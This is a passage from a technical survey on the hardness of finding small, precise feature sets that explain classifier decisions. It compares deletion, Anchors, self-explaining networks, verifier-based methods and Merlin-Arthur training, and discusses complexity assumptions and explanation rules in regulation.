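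When the classifier is monotone, the unwritten tree also has no errors. In *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) follow paths through a tree that agrees with a monotone classifier on every input. The tree's depth is polynomial in the largest number of features that can each change the decision alone on a single input, which is at most K. Every path is a sufficient reason, whatever the distribution of inputs. They use the tree to find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision.

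Finding the given input's own smallest sufficient reason can take many more queries. Gupta and Manoj consider a monotone classifier that returns 1 if more than k features are on and 0 if fewer than k are on. If exactly k are on, it returns 1 only for one secret set of k features. That set is the smallest sufficient reason for the all-ones input, and an algorithm can only search for it by trying sets of size k one at a time. To succeed with probability above 1/2, it must try about half of them, which for k = 10 and 100 features is nearly nine trillion.

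Any eleven features also form a sufficient reason for this input, so someone who accepts one extra feature does not have to search. This lower bound therefore applies only to the exact optimum, unlike the earlier hardness results for monotone formulas.

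## What do practical methods settle for, and what can they guarantee?

The algorithms with a proven limit on size either cover few types of classifier or allow far more features than anyone would read. The methods people use in practice have weaker guarantees. Some guarantee only that a user cannot drop any single feature from the answer. Others guarantee only the answer's precision, and some guarantee nothing for an individual input.

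### Dropping features one at a time

The simplest of these methods is the deletion procedure described earlier. In its basic form, it goes through the features once, one at a time, and drops a feature if the precision stays at least δ without it. Izza and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Valiant.

At precision 1, a single pass always ends in an irreducible set, because once a feature is necessary, it stays necessary as the set shrinks.

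Below precision 1, a necessary feature can become unnecessary. Take a classifier with three features that returns 1 if feature 3 is on and, in addition, feature 1 is on or feature 2 is off. For the input 111, the precisions include:

| Features fixed | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| none | 3/8 |

With δ = 0.7, deletion first tries to drop feature 1 but keeps it, because features 2 and 3 together have precision 1/2. It then drops feature 2 and keeps feature 3, so it returns features 1 and 3. Feature 3 alone would be enough, because feature 1 was necessary only while feature 2 was fixed.

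The algorithm in Izza and colleagues' paper makes a single pass, so it can keep a feature that becomes removable only after later deletions, which a second pass would find. The version by Arenas and colleagues starts again after every successful deletion and stops only when no single feature can be removed. For d features, this takes at most d(d + 1)/2 checks, or 5,050 for 100 features.

Starting again does not help if several features have to go together, as in the earlier classifier that returns 0 only when exactly one feature is 0. With twenty features, the all-ones input and j features free, the precision is 1 − j/2^j:

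| Free features | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.99998 |

With δ = 0.9, deletion keeps all twenty features, although the empty set is also precise enough. To get past the dip, it would have to drop six features at once. Any six will work for this classifier, but in general a method would have to find the right group of six among 38,760.

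### Why irreducible sets are hard to find in trees

Finding an irreducible δ-relevant set is hard even for decision trees if δ is part of the input. Arenas and colleagues call this more surprising than the hardness of finding a smallest set, because deletion easily finds irreducible sets when δ = 1.

The proof starts with a problem about logical formulas in which some variables have fixed values and the others are random. The problem is to decide whether we can make some of the fixed variables random too without lowering the average number of satisfied clauses.

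Suppose x, y and z are all fixed at 1 in a formula with nine clauses. Six clauses, such as (NOT x OR y), require each pair of variables to agree, and the other three are NOT x, NOT y and NOT z. The fixed values satisfy only the six agreement clauses. If we free one or two variables, the average number of satisfied clauses falls to 5.5. If we free all three, it returns to 6. Because of the agreement clauses, freeing the variables one at a time therefore lowers the average before it recovers. Arenas and colleagues show by a reduction from maximum clique that the general question is NP-hard, even when no clause has more than two variables.

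A decision tree can express this average as a precision. For a formula with 16 clauses, four extra features can select one clause at random, and the tree then tests the variables in that clause. The tree returns 1 if the clause is true, so the probability of a 1 is the average number of satisfied clauses divided by 16. The question of whether we can free some variables without lowering the average then becomes whether a given feature set has a smaller subset that is at least as precise.

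An algorithm that finds irreducible sets could answer this question if δ equalled the precision of the given set and the algorithm searched only inside that set. But it may return an irreducible set from elsewhere, so Arenas and colleagues need another construction to connect its answer to the original question. Their proof also relies on choosing δ for each tree, and they left open whether the problem is hard for a fixed threshold such as 0.9.

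The problem is easy for some trees, including those whose different parts have few features in common. A tree's split number measures this overlap. It is the largest number of features, over all nodes, that the tree tests both at or below a node and elsewhere. If the split number is at most a fixed constant c, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest δ-relevant set, which is also irreducible.

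The algorithm works from the leaves upwards. Suppose first that the split number is 0, so that no feature appears in two places. Let p(u, s) be the highest precision possible in the part of the tree below node u when at most s features are fixed. If u is a leaf, this is 1 or 0. Otherwise there are two options for the feature that u tests:

- Fixing it leads to the child v on the input's branch and gives p(v, s − 1).
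- Leaving it free averages the children a and b and gives (p(a, s₁) + p(b, s₂))/2, for the best way to split s into s₁ + s₂.

The larger result is p(u, s). If two branches share features, the same shared features must be fixed in both, so the algorithm stores a separate result for each choice of which ones to fix. There are up to 2^c results for each node and size, which is 8 for c = 3 but about a billion for c = 30. Kozachinskiy's hard trees are far outside this group because they repeat the same thousands of padding tests in many branches. Trees learned from data may also have large split numbers, since the most informative features tend to appear in many branches.

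Monotone trees are the other group for which an irreducible set is easy to find, since deletion always finds one for monotone classifiers, as shown earlier. Finding a smallest set for these trees is still hard at precision 1.

### Locally minimal sets in practice

If irreducible sets are too hard to find, a method can settle for a locally minimal set, from which no single feature can be removed without losing the required precision. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues developed this approach for decision trees in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), and Izza and colleagues extended it to naive Bayes and other types of classifiers.

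Features in these trees can have more than two values. In the researchers' small example, a tree has three features with 4, 4 and 2 possible values, so there are 32 inputs. Fixing the third feature leaves 16 completions, and 15 of them get the original decision. The third feature alone is therefore enough when δ = 0.93, whereas a sufficient reason needs the first and third features.

Deletion begins with the features on the input's path and tries the least important ones first. As a comparison, Izza and colleagues also used an SMT solver, which is a SAT solver extended with arithmetic, to look for the smallest set. They trained trees on public datasets and explained up to 500 inputs for each. With δ = 0.95, the averages were:

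| Dataset | Nodes in tree | Features on path | Size, deletion | Size, solver | Precision, deletion | Solver time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 1,241 | 10.7 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 0.986 | 5.4 |
| dermatology | 71 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.997 | 0.4 |
| kr-vs-kp | 231 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.981 | 1.0 |
| letter | 3,261 | 11.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.995 | 18.3 |
| soybean | 219 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
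| spambase | 141 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.965 | 2.2 |
| texture | 257 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.994 | 2.2 |

Deletion took about 0.01 seconds or less. At this threshold, at least 99% of the sets it found were irreducible on every dataset. At δ = 0.9, the lowest share for any dataset was 96.4%. Deletion seems to rarely stop at a reducible set in trees learned from data.

Lowering the precision removed few features on most of these datasets. For "letter", the average size fell only from 8.2 at precision 1 to 8.0 at δ = 0.95. The exception was "spambase", where the average size fell from 7.5 to 3.8 at δ = 0.95 and to 2.4 at δ = 0.9.

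The solver's sets may not be the smallest, because Izza and colleagues let it choose only from the features on the input's path. A feature elsewhere in the tree can do better. Suppose a tree works as follows:

- Test feature 1. If it is 0, return the value of feature 3.
- If feature 1 is 1, test feature 2. If that is 0, return the value of feature 3.
- If features 1 and 2 are both 1, return the value of feature 4.

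The path of the input 1111 tests features 1, 2 and 4. It does not test feature 3, but the classifier returns the value of feature 3 on three quarters of all completions. Fixing feature 3 alone therefore gives a precision of 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. No two features on the path give a precision above 3/4, so a search restricted to the path needs three features to reach 7/8. The measurements show that deletion does nearly as well as any method that uses only the path, but they do not show how close either comes to the optimum over all features.

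A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class. It adds up the logarithms of their probabilities for each class and chooses the class with the higher total. With two classes, this amounts to a linear classifier in which each value of a feature has its own weight. Counting completions is hard for linear classifiers in general, but only because the weights can have many digits. Izza and colleagues round them, usually to three decimal places, and count with a table. If C(k, r) is the number of ways in which the first k features can contribute a total of at most r, then

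C(k, r) = the sum of C(k − 1, r − w) over the weights w of feature k's possible values.

A fixed feature has only one possible value, so its sum has a single term. The table's size depends on the largest total, which rounding keeps manageable.

In one example, a classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young from which of five stations the person likes. For a listener who likes only stations 1 and 5, it predicts "young", and features 1, 2 and 5 form a sufficient reason. Starting from this set, with a required precision of δ = 0.85, deletion keeps feature 1 because features 2 and 5 have precision 3/4 without it. It then drops feature 2, because features 1 and 5 have precision 7/8, and keeps feature 5, because feature 1 alone has precision 9/16.

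In their tests on ten datasets with 10 to 37 features, Izza and colleagues shortened a sufficient reason only if it had more features than a chosen target. With a target of seven and δ = 0.95, the average size fell from 10.3 to 5.3 features on one mushroom dataset and from 10.7 to 5.1 on another. The average time over all tests was 0.33 seconds.

These sets can have a stronger guarantee than local minimality. The method starts from the highest-ranked features and normally drops the lowest-ranked ones first. If the features are binary, the remaining features are the top of the same ranking that Subercaseaux and colleagues proved optimal for linear classifiers, so they form a smallest δ-relevant set for the classifier with rounded weights.

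### Growing a rule with Anchors

Anchors works in the opposite direction and needs only the classifier's decisions. It uses a beam search, which starts with an empty rule, tries adding each possible condition, and keeps a few of the most precise candidates. It then extends these by another condition, repeating until at least one passes the precision threshold with high confidence. It estimates precision by sampling and uses most of its samples on candidates that are hard to tell apart.

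The rule that Anchors returns has a statistical guarantee of precision on the distribution Anchors samples from, but no bound on its length. Keeping several candidates helps only a little with the earlier parity problem. If the decision is the parity of two features out of 100, a beam of ten candidates has only a 19% chance of including at least one of the two. If it misses both, Anchors can't find the two-feature rule, and any rule it does find will be longer.

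Izza and colleagues ran Anchors on the same trees with its default threshold of 0.95 and gave it uniformly sampled data to match their own definition of precision:

| Dataset | Size, deletion | Size, Anchors | Precision, Anchors | Time in seconds, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 6.3 | 10.0 | 0.94 | 2 |
| dermatology | 4.1 | 13.1 | 0.87 | 25 |
| kr-vs-kp | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.97 | 2 |
| letter | 8.0 | 13.7 | 0.66 | 10 |
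| soybean | 6.4 | 19.2 | 0.75 | 39 |
| spambase | 3.8 | 28.0 | 0.65 | 835 |
| texture | 5.4 | 17.5 | 0.32 | 402 |

Anchors reached an average precision of 0.95 on only one dataset. Some of the shortfall may come from its sampling. Izza and colleagues note that its implementation can generate samples outside the distribution of the data it receives. When that happens, its guarantee applies to different completions from the ones they measured. Anchors also had a harder task, because deletion could use the tree's structure and start from the features on the input's path. On "spambase", 86% of the features in Anchors' rules were not on that path.

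### Networks that select their own features

Counting completions exactly is not possible for large neural networks, and searching with repeated samples is slow. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* proposes training the network itself to produce the feature set.

The network has two outputs that share the same hidden layers. One is the usual prediction, and the other is a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features whose number is at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each example passes through the network twice. On the second pass, the selected features keep their values and the others receive new ones. Training then minimises

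L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card.

L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_faith penalises a different decision on the second pass, and L_card is the sum of the numbers assigned to the features, so it favours small sets. The weights λ and ξ balance the three terms. The new values can be random, set to a fixed baseline, or produced by an attack that makes small changes to alter the decision.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur compare the trained networks with Anchors and with SIS, another heuristic that searches for a sufficient set after training. Their results for random values cover handwritten digits (MNIST), film reviews (IMDB) and pairs of sentences (SNLI):

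| Data | Method | Features selected | Inputs whose set keeps the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | self-explaining network | 0.65% | 99.1% |
| MNIST | Anchors | 8.98% | 91.1% |
| MNIST | SIS | 2.35% | 90.7% |
| IMDB | self-explaining network | 49.7% | 95.7% |
| IMDB | Anchors | 1.12% | 89.1% |
| IMDB | SIS | 22.6% | 89.0% |
| SNLI | self-explaining network | 53.7% | 95.4% |
| SNLI | Anchors | 10% | 35.2% |
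| SNLI | SIS | 12.7% | 44.8% |

The trained networks need about a millisecond or less for each explanation. Anchors took 22 seconds on average per film review and exceeded a ten-minute limit on 20% of reviews. But training the networks takes at least twice the usual computation and can make their predictions worse. With random values in training, accuracy rose slightly on MNIST and fell by less than one percentage point on the two language tasks. With training against small attacks, it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet photographs.

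The text explanations contain about half the words, which is little help to a reader. In a separate test on MNIST, Bassan, Eliav and Gur found that explanation size settles at 50% when the penalty on size is very weak. They attribute this to the random starting values of the second output, about half of which exceed the threshold of 0.5. Training may therefore have done little to shorten the language networks' explanations. A stronger penalty would give smaller sets, but they would probably be less precise.

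The methods in the table also explain different kinds of networks. Anchors and SIS explain ordinary networks, whereas the self-explaining networks were trained on partly random inputs. This training makes high precision easier to reach but can make the explanation less informative.

On MNIST, the selected 0.65% is about five of 784 pixels, which is very few for recognising a digit. Since the border of these images is always black, a network could reserve a different set of five border pixels for each digit. It could select the set for "3" whenever the input is a 3, and learn to classify an otherwise random image as "3" whenever those five pixels are black. The set would be precise for this network, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the digit's shape. This is only a possibility, but none of the three training terms penalises it.

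### Verifying a set on a smaller network

Where even a rare failure matters, a method can replace sampling with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to the free features alters the decision. Because the required precision is then 1, a single pass of deletion finds an irreducible set if the verifier always reaches an answer. But each check is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and deletion needs one check per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image.

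*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by checking a smaller network, made by merging neurons that behave alike. The method tracks the largest error that merging can cause, so the smaller network returns a range for each class instead of a single score. A feature set is sufficient for the smaller network if the lowest possible score for the original decision is at least as high as the highest possible score for every other class. Because the ranges include the merging error, the set is then also sufficient for the original network.

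The example network has three inputs and, for the input (0, 1, 1), gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. To check whether features 2 and 3 are enough to guarantee the decision, the method fixes them at 1 and lets feature 1 vary between 0 and 1. A hidden neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 then has a value between 3 and 5. Carrying the hidden neurons' ranges through to the outputs gives scores of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Features 2 and 3 therefore guarantee the decision, because the lowest possible score for class 2 is higher than the highest possible score for class 1.

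Merging neurons can widen the ranges. If the ranges overlap, the check fails, even though the set may be sufficient for the original network. The method therefore begins with a very small network and drops all the features it can. It then restores some neurons and tries to drop more features. Every set along the way is sufficient, so a user can stop early and accept a larger one. If the process runs to the end, the final set is irreducible for the original network.

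Bassan and colleagues report much smaller explanations and shorter running times than earlier verification-based methods. They also find that the sets returned by heuristics usually fail the formal check. However, the guarantee covers only inputs within a chosen distance of the original, so each free pixel may change only slightly. A set that passes may still fail when the free pixels are completely random.

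### What a user can check afterwards

A user can check the precision of any feature set, however it was found, by running the classifier on a few hundred to a few thousand sampled completions. These completions should be new, because a search that compares many sets on the same samples tends to pick a set that happened to do well on them.

No comparable test exists for whether a set is as small as possible. In the earlier reduction from SAT, a classifier built from an unsatisfiable formula has no small precise set, so a short proof that the smallest set is large would also prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. If such proofs always existed and were easy to check, NP would equal coNP, which few researchers believe. So even a method that returns a smallest set cannot, in general, give the user a short proof that no smaller one exists.

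A user can still rule out very small sets by trying them all. A classifier with 100 features has 5,051 sets of at most two features. With γ = 0.1, about 3,100 samples per set keep the total probability of error below 0.001. If none of the sets passes, the smallest δ-relevant set has at least three features, so a set of six is at most twice as large as necessary. Testing all 5,051 sets takes about 16 seconds at a million classifier runs per second. Including sets of three features raises the time to about ten minutes, and including sets of four raises it to about five hours.

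### Training against an adversary

Wäldchen and others developed the Merlin-Arthur classifier to make precision measurable in another way. The names come from a type of proof system in complexity theory, in which Merlin supplies a proof and Arthur checks it. Here, Arthur is a network that receives only a few selected features of an input. Merlin is a program that selects features to make Arthur output the correct class, and a third program, Morgana, selects features to make it output a wrong one. Arthur can also output "don't know". Training rewards Arthur for classifying Merlin's selections correctly and for not giving the wrong class on Morgana's.

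Morgana makes codes like the border-pixel one useless. If five black border pixels convinced Arthur that an image shows a 3, Morgana could select the same pixels in an image of a 7. To resist her, Arthur has to rely on features that occur mainly in images of the correct class.

Precision here means how often a real input with the selected features belongs to the class in question, rather than how often a random completion keeps a classifier's decision. Users don't have to generate realistic completions, because they only need to measure two error rates on new data. Let ε_c be the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur, and ε_s the share on which Morgana deceives him.

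Suppose half of all images show cats and half show dogs, and that Merlin always uses the same pattern as evidence for cats. The pattern must then occur in at least a share 1 − ε_c of cat images. If Morgana finds it in every dog image that contains it, it occurs in at most a share ε_s of dog images. Among all images with the pattern, the share that show cats is therefore at least

(1 − ε_c)/(1 − ε_c + ε_s).

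With ε_c = 0.1 and ε_s = 0.05, this is about 0.95.

The bound weakens if Merlin uses many different patterns. Suppose there are ten cat images, each with its own pattern, and ten dog images, one of which contains all ten patterns. Morgana can deceive Arthur only with that one dog image, so ε_s is 0.1. But each pattern occurs in one cat image and one dog image, so its precision is 1/2. The general guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how strongly the patterns of one class cluster in images of the other.

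The guarantee also requires Morgana to be strong enough. If she finds the pattern in only half of the dog images that contain it, the pattern may occur in twice as many dog images as her success rate suggests, and the bound in the cat example falls from 0.95 to 0.90. If she finds it in only a tenth of them, the bound is 0.64. Arthur's low error rate against a weak Morgana is therefore poor evidence of precision. She has to find Merlin's patterns in images of the other class about as reliably as he finds them in images of his own, though she does not have to solve the search problem for every possible classifier.

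## What do the hardness results assume, and how far do they reach?

Each hardness result depends on an unproven assumption, because if P equalled NP, polynomial-time algorithms could find the smallest sufficient reason for any circuit and, with a precision gap, the smallest δ-relevant set. Some results need stronger assumptions than others.

### The assumptions compared

| Task | Algorithms ruled out | Assumption | Relation to P ≠ NP |
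|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers, exact size, δ part of the input | polynomial time | FP ≠ #P | follows from it |
| Circuits, precision below 1, factor d^(1−α) | polynomial time | P ≠ NP | identical |
| The same task | randomized polynomial time | NP is not inside BPP | implies it |
| Decision trees, precision below 1, factor d^(1−α), with a gap | polynomial time | SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm | implies it |
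| Circuits, precision 1, factor d^(1−ε) | polynomial time with a SAT solver | the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | implies it |
| Monotone networks, precision 1, exact size k | time f(k) · n^c | FPT ≠ W[2] | implies it |

FP ≠ #P is the safest assumption. Counting a formula's satisfying assignments shows whether any exist, so FP = #P would imply P = NP. The hardness result for exact search on circuits needs only this assumption, because NP^PP would collapse to P if majority counting were easy.

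The assumption for trees is stronger than P ≠ NP but still modest. For a formula with 1,000 variables, a quasi-polynomial running time of n^(log n) is about 10^30 steps, while trying all assignments takes about 10^301. The exponential time hypothesis, a common conjecture that SAT requires exponential time even with three variables per clause, would also rule out a quasi-polynomial algorithm for SAT.

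At perfect precision, P ≠ NP is enough to rule out ordinary polynomial-time algorithms. The stronger assumption is needed only to rule out algorithms that can call a SAT solver. If such an algorithm achieved the approximation factor d^(1−ε) for circuits, it could solve every problem in NP^NP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its first few levels.

Later papers don't always distinguish these assumptions. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) write that the smallest set is NP-hard to approximate within d^(1−α) for both neural networks and decision trees, citing Kozachinskiy for trees. Kozachinskiy proved a weaker result, because his reduction takes quasi-polynomial time and NP-hardness requires a polynomial-time reduction. If SAT had a quasi-polynomial algorithm, his theorem would no longer rule anything out. Subercaseaux and colleagues state the assumption correctly.

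Their claim still holds if the set must reach the full precision threshold. The small tree inside Kozachinskiy's construction then gives NP-hardness at a threshold of 7/8, and joining it by OR or AND to a small independent tree moves the threshold to any other fixed value, as in the NP^PP proof. But NP-hardness remains unproven for algorithms that may return a less precise set.

### Randomized algorithms

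Practical methods estimate precision by sampling, so they sometimes fail. Wäldchen and colleagues assume only P ≠ NP, which does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that is allowed to fail occasionally. Their reduction also rules out such algorithms under the stronger assumption that NP is not contained in BPP.

Suppose a randomized polynomial-time algorithm achieves the factor d^(1−α) with probability at least 2/3 on every input. We can translate a formula into a circuit as before and run the algorithm on it. With probability at least 2/3, the output is below m if the formula is satisfiable and above m if it is not. This would put SAT in BPP, and since every problem in NP reduces to SAT, all of NP would be in BPP.

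If the algorithm returns a set, we can also use it to find a satisfying assignment. In the 918-feature example with the satisfiable formula, the set has at most 454 features and a precision of at least 0.5. It leaves at least 449 padding features free, so the padding is almost never all 1s in a random completion. The formula must therefore be true in at least about half of the completions. If we draw 20 random completions and check each against the formula, we will find a satisfying assignment with a probability of about 0.999999.

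Blanc and colleagues use the same assumption to rule out randomized algorithms that work at perfect precision without a SAT solver. If P = BPP, this assumption is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

### Does it help if very few features are enough?

In the hard circuits, the size of the smallest set grows with the formula. A user might hope that the search is easier when five features are enough. Brute force is then polynomial, but it can still take far too long. With γ = 0.1, a total error probability below 0.001 and a million classifier runs per second, testing every set of five features takes:

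| Features d | Sets of five | Samples per set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 million | 5,009 | 4.4 days |
| 784 | 2.4 trillion | 7,086 | about 550 years |

A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm, which takes time f(k) · n^c for an input of length n and some constant c, would be much faster. For example, an algorithm with running time 2^k · d² would take about 20 million steps for k = 5 and d = 784.

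Koriche and colleagues report that finding a smallest set is W[2]-hard in k, even for monotone neural networks at precision 1. They credit this result to a 2023 paper by Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider. The earlier reduction from hitting set to monotone classifiers proves it directly, because finding a hitting set of size k is a standard W[2]-complete problem. An algorithm with running time f(k) · n^c would make every problem in W[2] fixed-parameter tractable, which would refute the exponential time hypothesis.

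Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) generalise this type of argument in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*. One of their conditions is that, for any family of feature sets, a class of models contains an easily built model that returns 1 when every feature in at least one of the sets is on. They show that hard problems such as hitting set can then be translated into explanation problems for that class.

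W[2]-hardness does not rule out an algorithm with running time n^(k/2), which would make the search for five pixels out of 784 much faster than brute force. However, the exponential time hypothesis implies that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to k.

Accepting a larger set does not remove this obstacle at precision 1. Karthik, Laekhanukar and Manurangsi proved in 2018 that, unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm with running time f(k) · n^c can always find a hitting set of at most g(k) elements when one of k elements exists, whatever computable function g is. The reduction above preserves sizes, so the same limit applies to sufficient reasons for monotone classifiers and decision trees. The greedy algorithm for trees is consistent with this limit because its factor of 1 + ln L depends on the size of the tree and not only on k.

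This argument does not extend directly to lower precision. The earlier constructions for precision below 1 replace each feature with a block whose length grows with the number of features, so the size of the smallest set depends on more than k. Koriche and colleagues cite W[2]-hardness and the factor d^(1−α) as separate results, and cite no result that combines them.

For circuits at precision 1, even k = 0 is hard. The empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the classifier gives every input the same decision, and checking this is coNP-complete. Ordyniak and colleagues call this check the "homogeneous model problem" and base many of their hardness proofs on it. The problem is also hard for decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules with a default decision. Each rule is easy to read, but checking whether the rules together cover every input is coNP-complete.

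### One hidden layer is enough

Wäldchen and colleagues state in their conclusion that neural networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can represent their hard cases. Wäldchen later writes that the hardness holds "even for two-layer neural networks". Neither source gives a separate proof, but both claims can be confirmed with a short construction.

A ReLU unit can check whether a group of s features is all 1s by adding them up and subtracting s − 1. The result is 1 if they are all on and at most 0 otherwise, which the unit turns into 0. For the satisfiable formula in the 918-feature example, six such units are enough:

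- A1, A2 and A3 check the blocks for x1, x2 and x3
- A12 and A13 each check two blocks together
- P checks the padding

The network returns 1 if

2·A1 + A2 + A3 − 2·A12 − A13 + 3·P − 1 > 0.

If only the block for x1 is all 1s, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the network returns 1, as it should for a satisfying assignment. If the block for x2 is also all 1s, the total falls to 2 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 0 and the network returns 0, because the clause (NOT x1 OR NOT x2) is false. If all the padding is on, the total is positive whatever values the blocks have.

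The weights come from counting violated clauses. For example, 1 − A1 − A2 + A12 equals 1 if (x1 OR x2) is violated and 0 otherwise. A clause with three variables needs at most seven units, so the method works for every formula with at most three variables per clause, and SAT is NP-complete even for these formulas. Because the network computes the same function as the original circuit, the whole theorem also holds for networks, including the precision gap and the factor d^(1−α).

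This network has one hidden layer and an output layer, which matches Wäldchen's "two-layer". Repeating units can keep all the weights at −1, 0 or 1, but P still subtracts 902, and that number grows with the padding. With a second hidden layer, no weight or constant has to exceed 1 in size. The first hidden layer turns each feature into its opposite, and each unit in the second subtracts the opposites in its group from 1.

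A network with no hidden layer is a linear classifier, for which ranking and sampling efficiently find small, precise feature sets. Adding a single hidden layer is enough to make the search hard, so limiting a network's depth cannot restore the guarantee unless it removes all the hidden layers.

### Other ways to fill in the free features

Most of the proofs assume that the free features are uniformly random. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that their results also hold for many of the local distributions that Anchors might use, which favour completions close to the input. Koriche and colleagues study distributions in which σ controls how close the completions stay to the input, and the conjecture holds for these as long as σ stays fixed while the circuit grows.

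Longer blocks are enough to adapt the proof. At σ = 3, a free feature keeps its value with probability 0.953, so a short free block would often remain all 1s. With three variables and δ = 0.9, each block needs 71 features instead of 5. For a precision gap of 0.4, the number of padding features rises from 2 to 15.

But the search becomes trivial if the completions are too close to the input. At σ = 7, a random completion of an input with 100 features is identical to the input with probability 0.91. The empty set then has a precision above 0.9 for every classifier, even though it explains nothing about the decision.

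Completions can also come from a fixed dataset, which Bassan and colleagues describe as a natural substitute when the true distribution is too difficult to approximate. If precision is measured only over the data points that agree with the input on the chosen features, the search needs only the classifier's decision on each data point, so the classifier's internal complexity no longer matters.

At precision 1, this makes a good approximation possible for any classifier, including a neural network. The greedy hitting-set method takes its lists from the data points with a different decision. It finds a feature set at most 1 + ln N times as large as the smallest, where N is the number of these points. For 10,000 points, the factor is 10.2.

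But as with average precision, a set has precision 1 for every classifier if its features distinguish the input from all other data points. If the free features instead take their values from a data point, as with the fixed baselines discussed earlier, the problem is hard again.

Wäldchen and colleagues also object that realistic completions can hide what a faulty classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. If realistic completions always show boats on water, fixing the boat also keeps water in the picture, so the boat seems to explain the decision. Uniformly random completions break this link, so the decision remains stable only if the water is fixed.

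Considering only plausible completions can even make the search harder. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study explanations with a second function that determines which inputs are plausible. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, list the following results for smallest sufficient reasons, where the plausibility function may be any ReLU network:

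| Classifier | All completions | Plausible completions only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial time | NP^NP-complete |
| Free binary decision diagram | NP-complete | NP^NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP^NP-complete | NP^NP-complete |

A simple classifier can be hard to explain because the plausibility function can be complex. Suppose a linear classifier returns 1 only if 1,000 particular features are all on, and they are all on in the input being explained. Call an input plausible if these features are all on or if some circuit C returns 0 on the remaining features. A set that leaves at least one of the 1,000 features free is sufficient exactly when it forces C to return 1. Finding a small sufficient reason for the linear classifier therefore means finding one for C.

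### Trained networks

All of these theorems concern algorithms that must work for every classifier of a given type. The hard networks are built to contain a logical formula, and no theorem implies that training produces anything similar. A fast method could exist for networks trained on X-rays, for example, even if P ≠ NP.

Limits on depth and weights do not exclude the hard cases, so Wäldchen and colleagues see restrictions based on the structure of the training data as the only remaining route to a guarantee. They think researchers do not yet understand this structure well enough, and recommend heuristics with thorough numerical tests in the meantime.

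For large networks, such tests can show that a heuristic's feature set is precise, but they usually can't show how much larger it is than necessary. The method in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* is compatible with the hardness results because it trains a network to select its own features rather than explain any given network.

The worst case matters more if a developer has something to hide. Wäldchen gives the example of an auditor who wants to check whether a company's hiring system bases decisions on gender or race. Even if P ≠ NP, a dishonest company may not know how to build a network that is hard to explain, because P ≠ NP implies only that hard formulas exist. Cryptography relies on a stronger assumption, that people can generate hard problems along with their solutions.

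Under that assumption, a company could write such a problem as a formula and build it into a network with one hidden layer. The company would know a small, precise feature set for the all-ones input, but an auditor would have no practical way to find one. An auditor who found one could sample completions to get a satisfying assignment, as shown earlier, which would break the cryptography. The company could still reveal its set, and the auditor could check the set's precision with a few hundred samples.

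Wäldchen's alternative is for the auditor to test a Merlin-Arthur classifier with a separate Morgana. He concludes that this requires computing resources comparable to the company's.

### Rules that require explanations

Artelt and colleagues discuss what computational hardness means for regulation such as the EU AI Act. Their survey mainly covers counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to an input that would alter the decision. They also prove a new result for a version of the counterfactual problem that minimises the prediction error plus λ times a penalty for the changes. For any polynomial p, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this minimum within a factor of 2^(p(n)) unless P = NP, even for ReLU networks with n units and one hidden layer.

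The factor can be this large because the minimum can be extremely close to zero. If some change gives exactly the desired prediction, only the cost term remains, and a small λ makes it tiny; otherwise, some prediction error always remains. The result therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to find any successful change. That difficulty does not arise when searching for a precise feature set, because fixing every feature always gives one.

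Artelt and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to accept an explanation with useful properties instead of seeking the best one. They argue that some types of classifier may be unsuitable for applications that require an optimal explanation. They also warn that heuristics must be compatible with regulatory requirements, and call for more average-case analysis.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for both decision trees and monotone classifiers, by the earlier hitting-set argument. The survey's table of sufficient reasons lists this problem as solvable in polynomial time for both, but the polynomial-time methods find only irreducible sets, so a regulator should be careful with the table.

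A law requiring the shortest sufficient explanation could therefore be impractical even for decision trees. A minimum precision would be easier to enforce if the law also specified how to fill in the free features, because an inspector could then check any explanation by sampling.
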